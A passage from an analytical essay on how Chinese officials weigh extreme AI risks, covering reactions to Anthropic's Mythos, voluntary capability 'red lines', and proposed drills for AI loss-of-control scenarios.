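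The predictions about costs distinguish the readings best, and they count against the idea that worry about extreme harm is a main influence on policy. Some leaders may still be worried. Sheehan's contacts told him in 2025 that officials may be concerned without having decided what to do about it, and the release of Anthropic's Mythos in 2026 may have changed some minds. People who dealt with different parts of the bureaucracy gave him conflicting accounts of the reaction. Some officials treated Mythos as another cybersecurity problem, while others seemed shaken.

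The existing thresholds for extreme risks are voluntary. Shanghai AI Laboratory has drawn up "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, and the China AI Safety and Development Association listed early warning thresholds for catastrophic risks among its aims in early 2025. Neither can make a company stop. Weng warned that a risk control system becomes merely declaratory if it doesn't hold the people who create the risk responsible, and these thresholds have that weakness.

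Drills would be a first step that requires few resources. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has proposed that China and the United States hold joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, partly because one side could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. A ministry could also rehearse its response to a loss of control on its own without telling the public, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no rehearsal has taken place.
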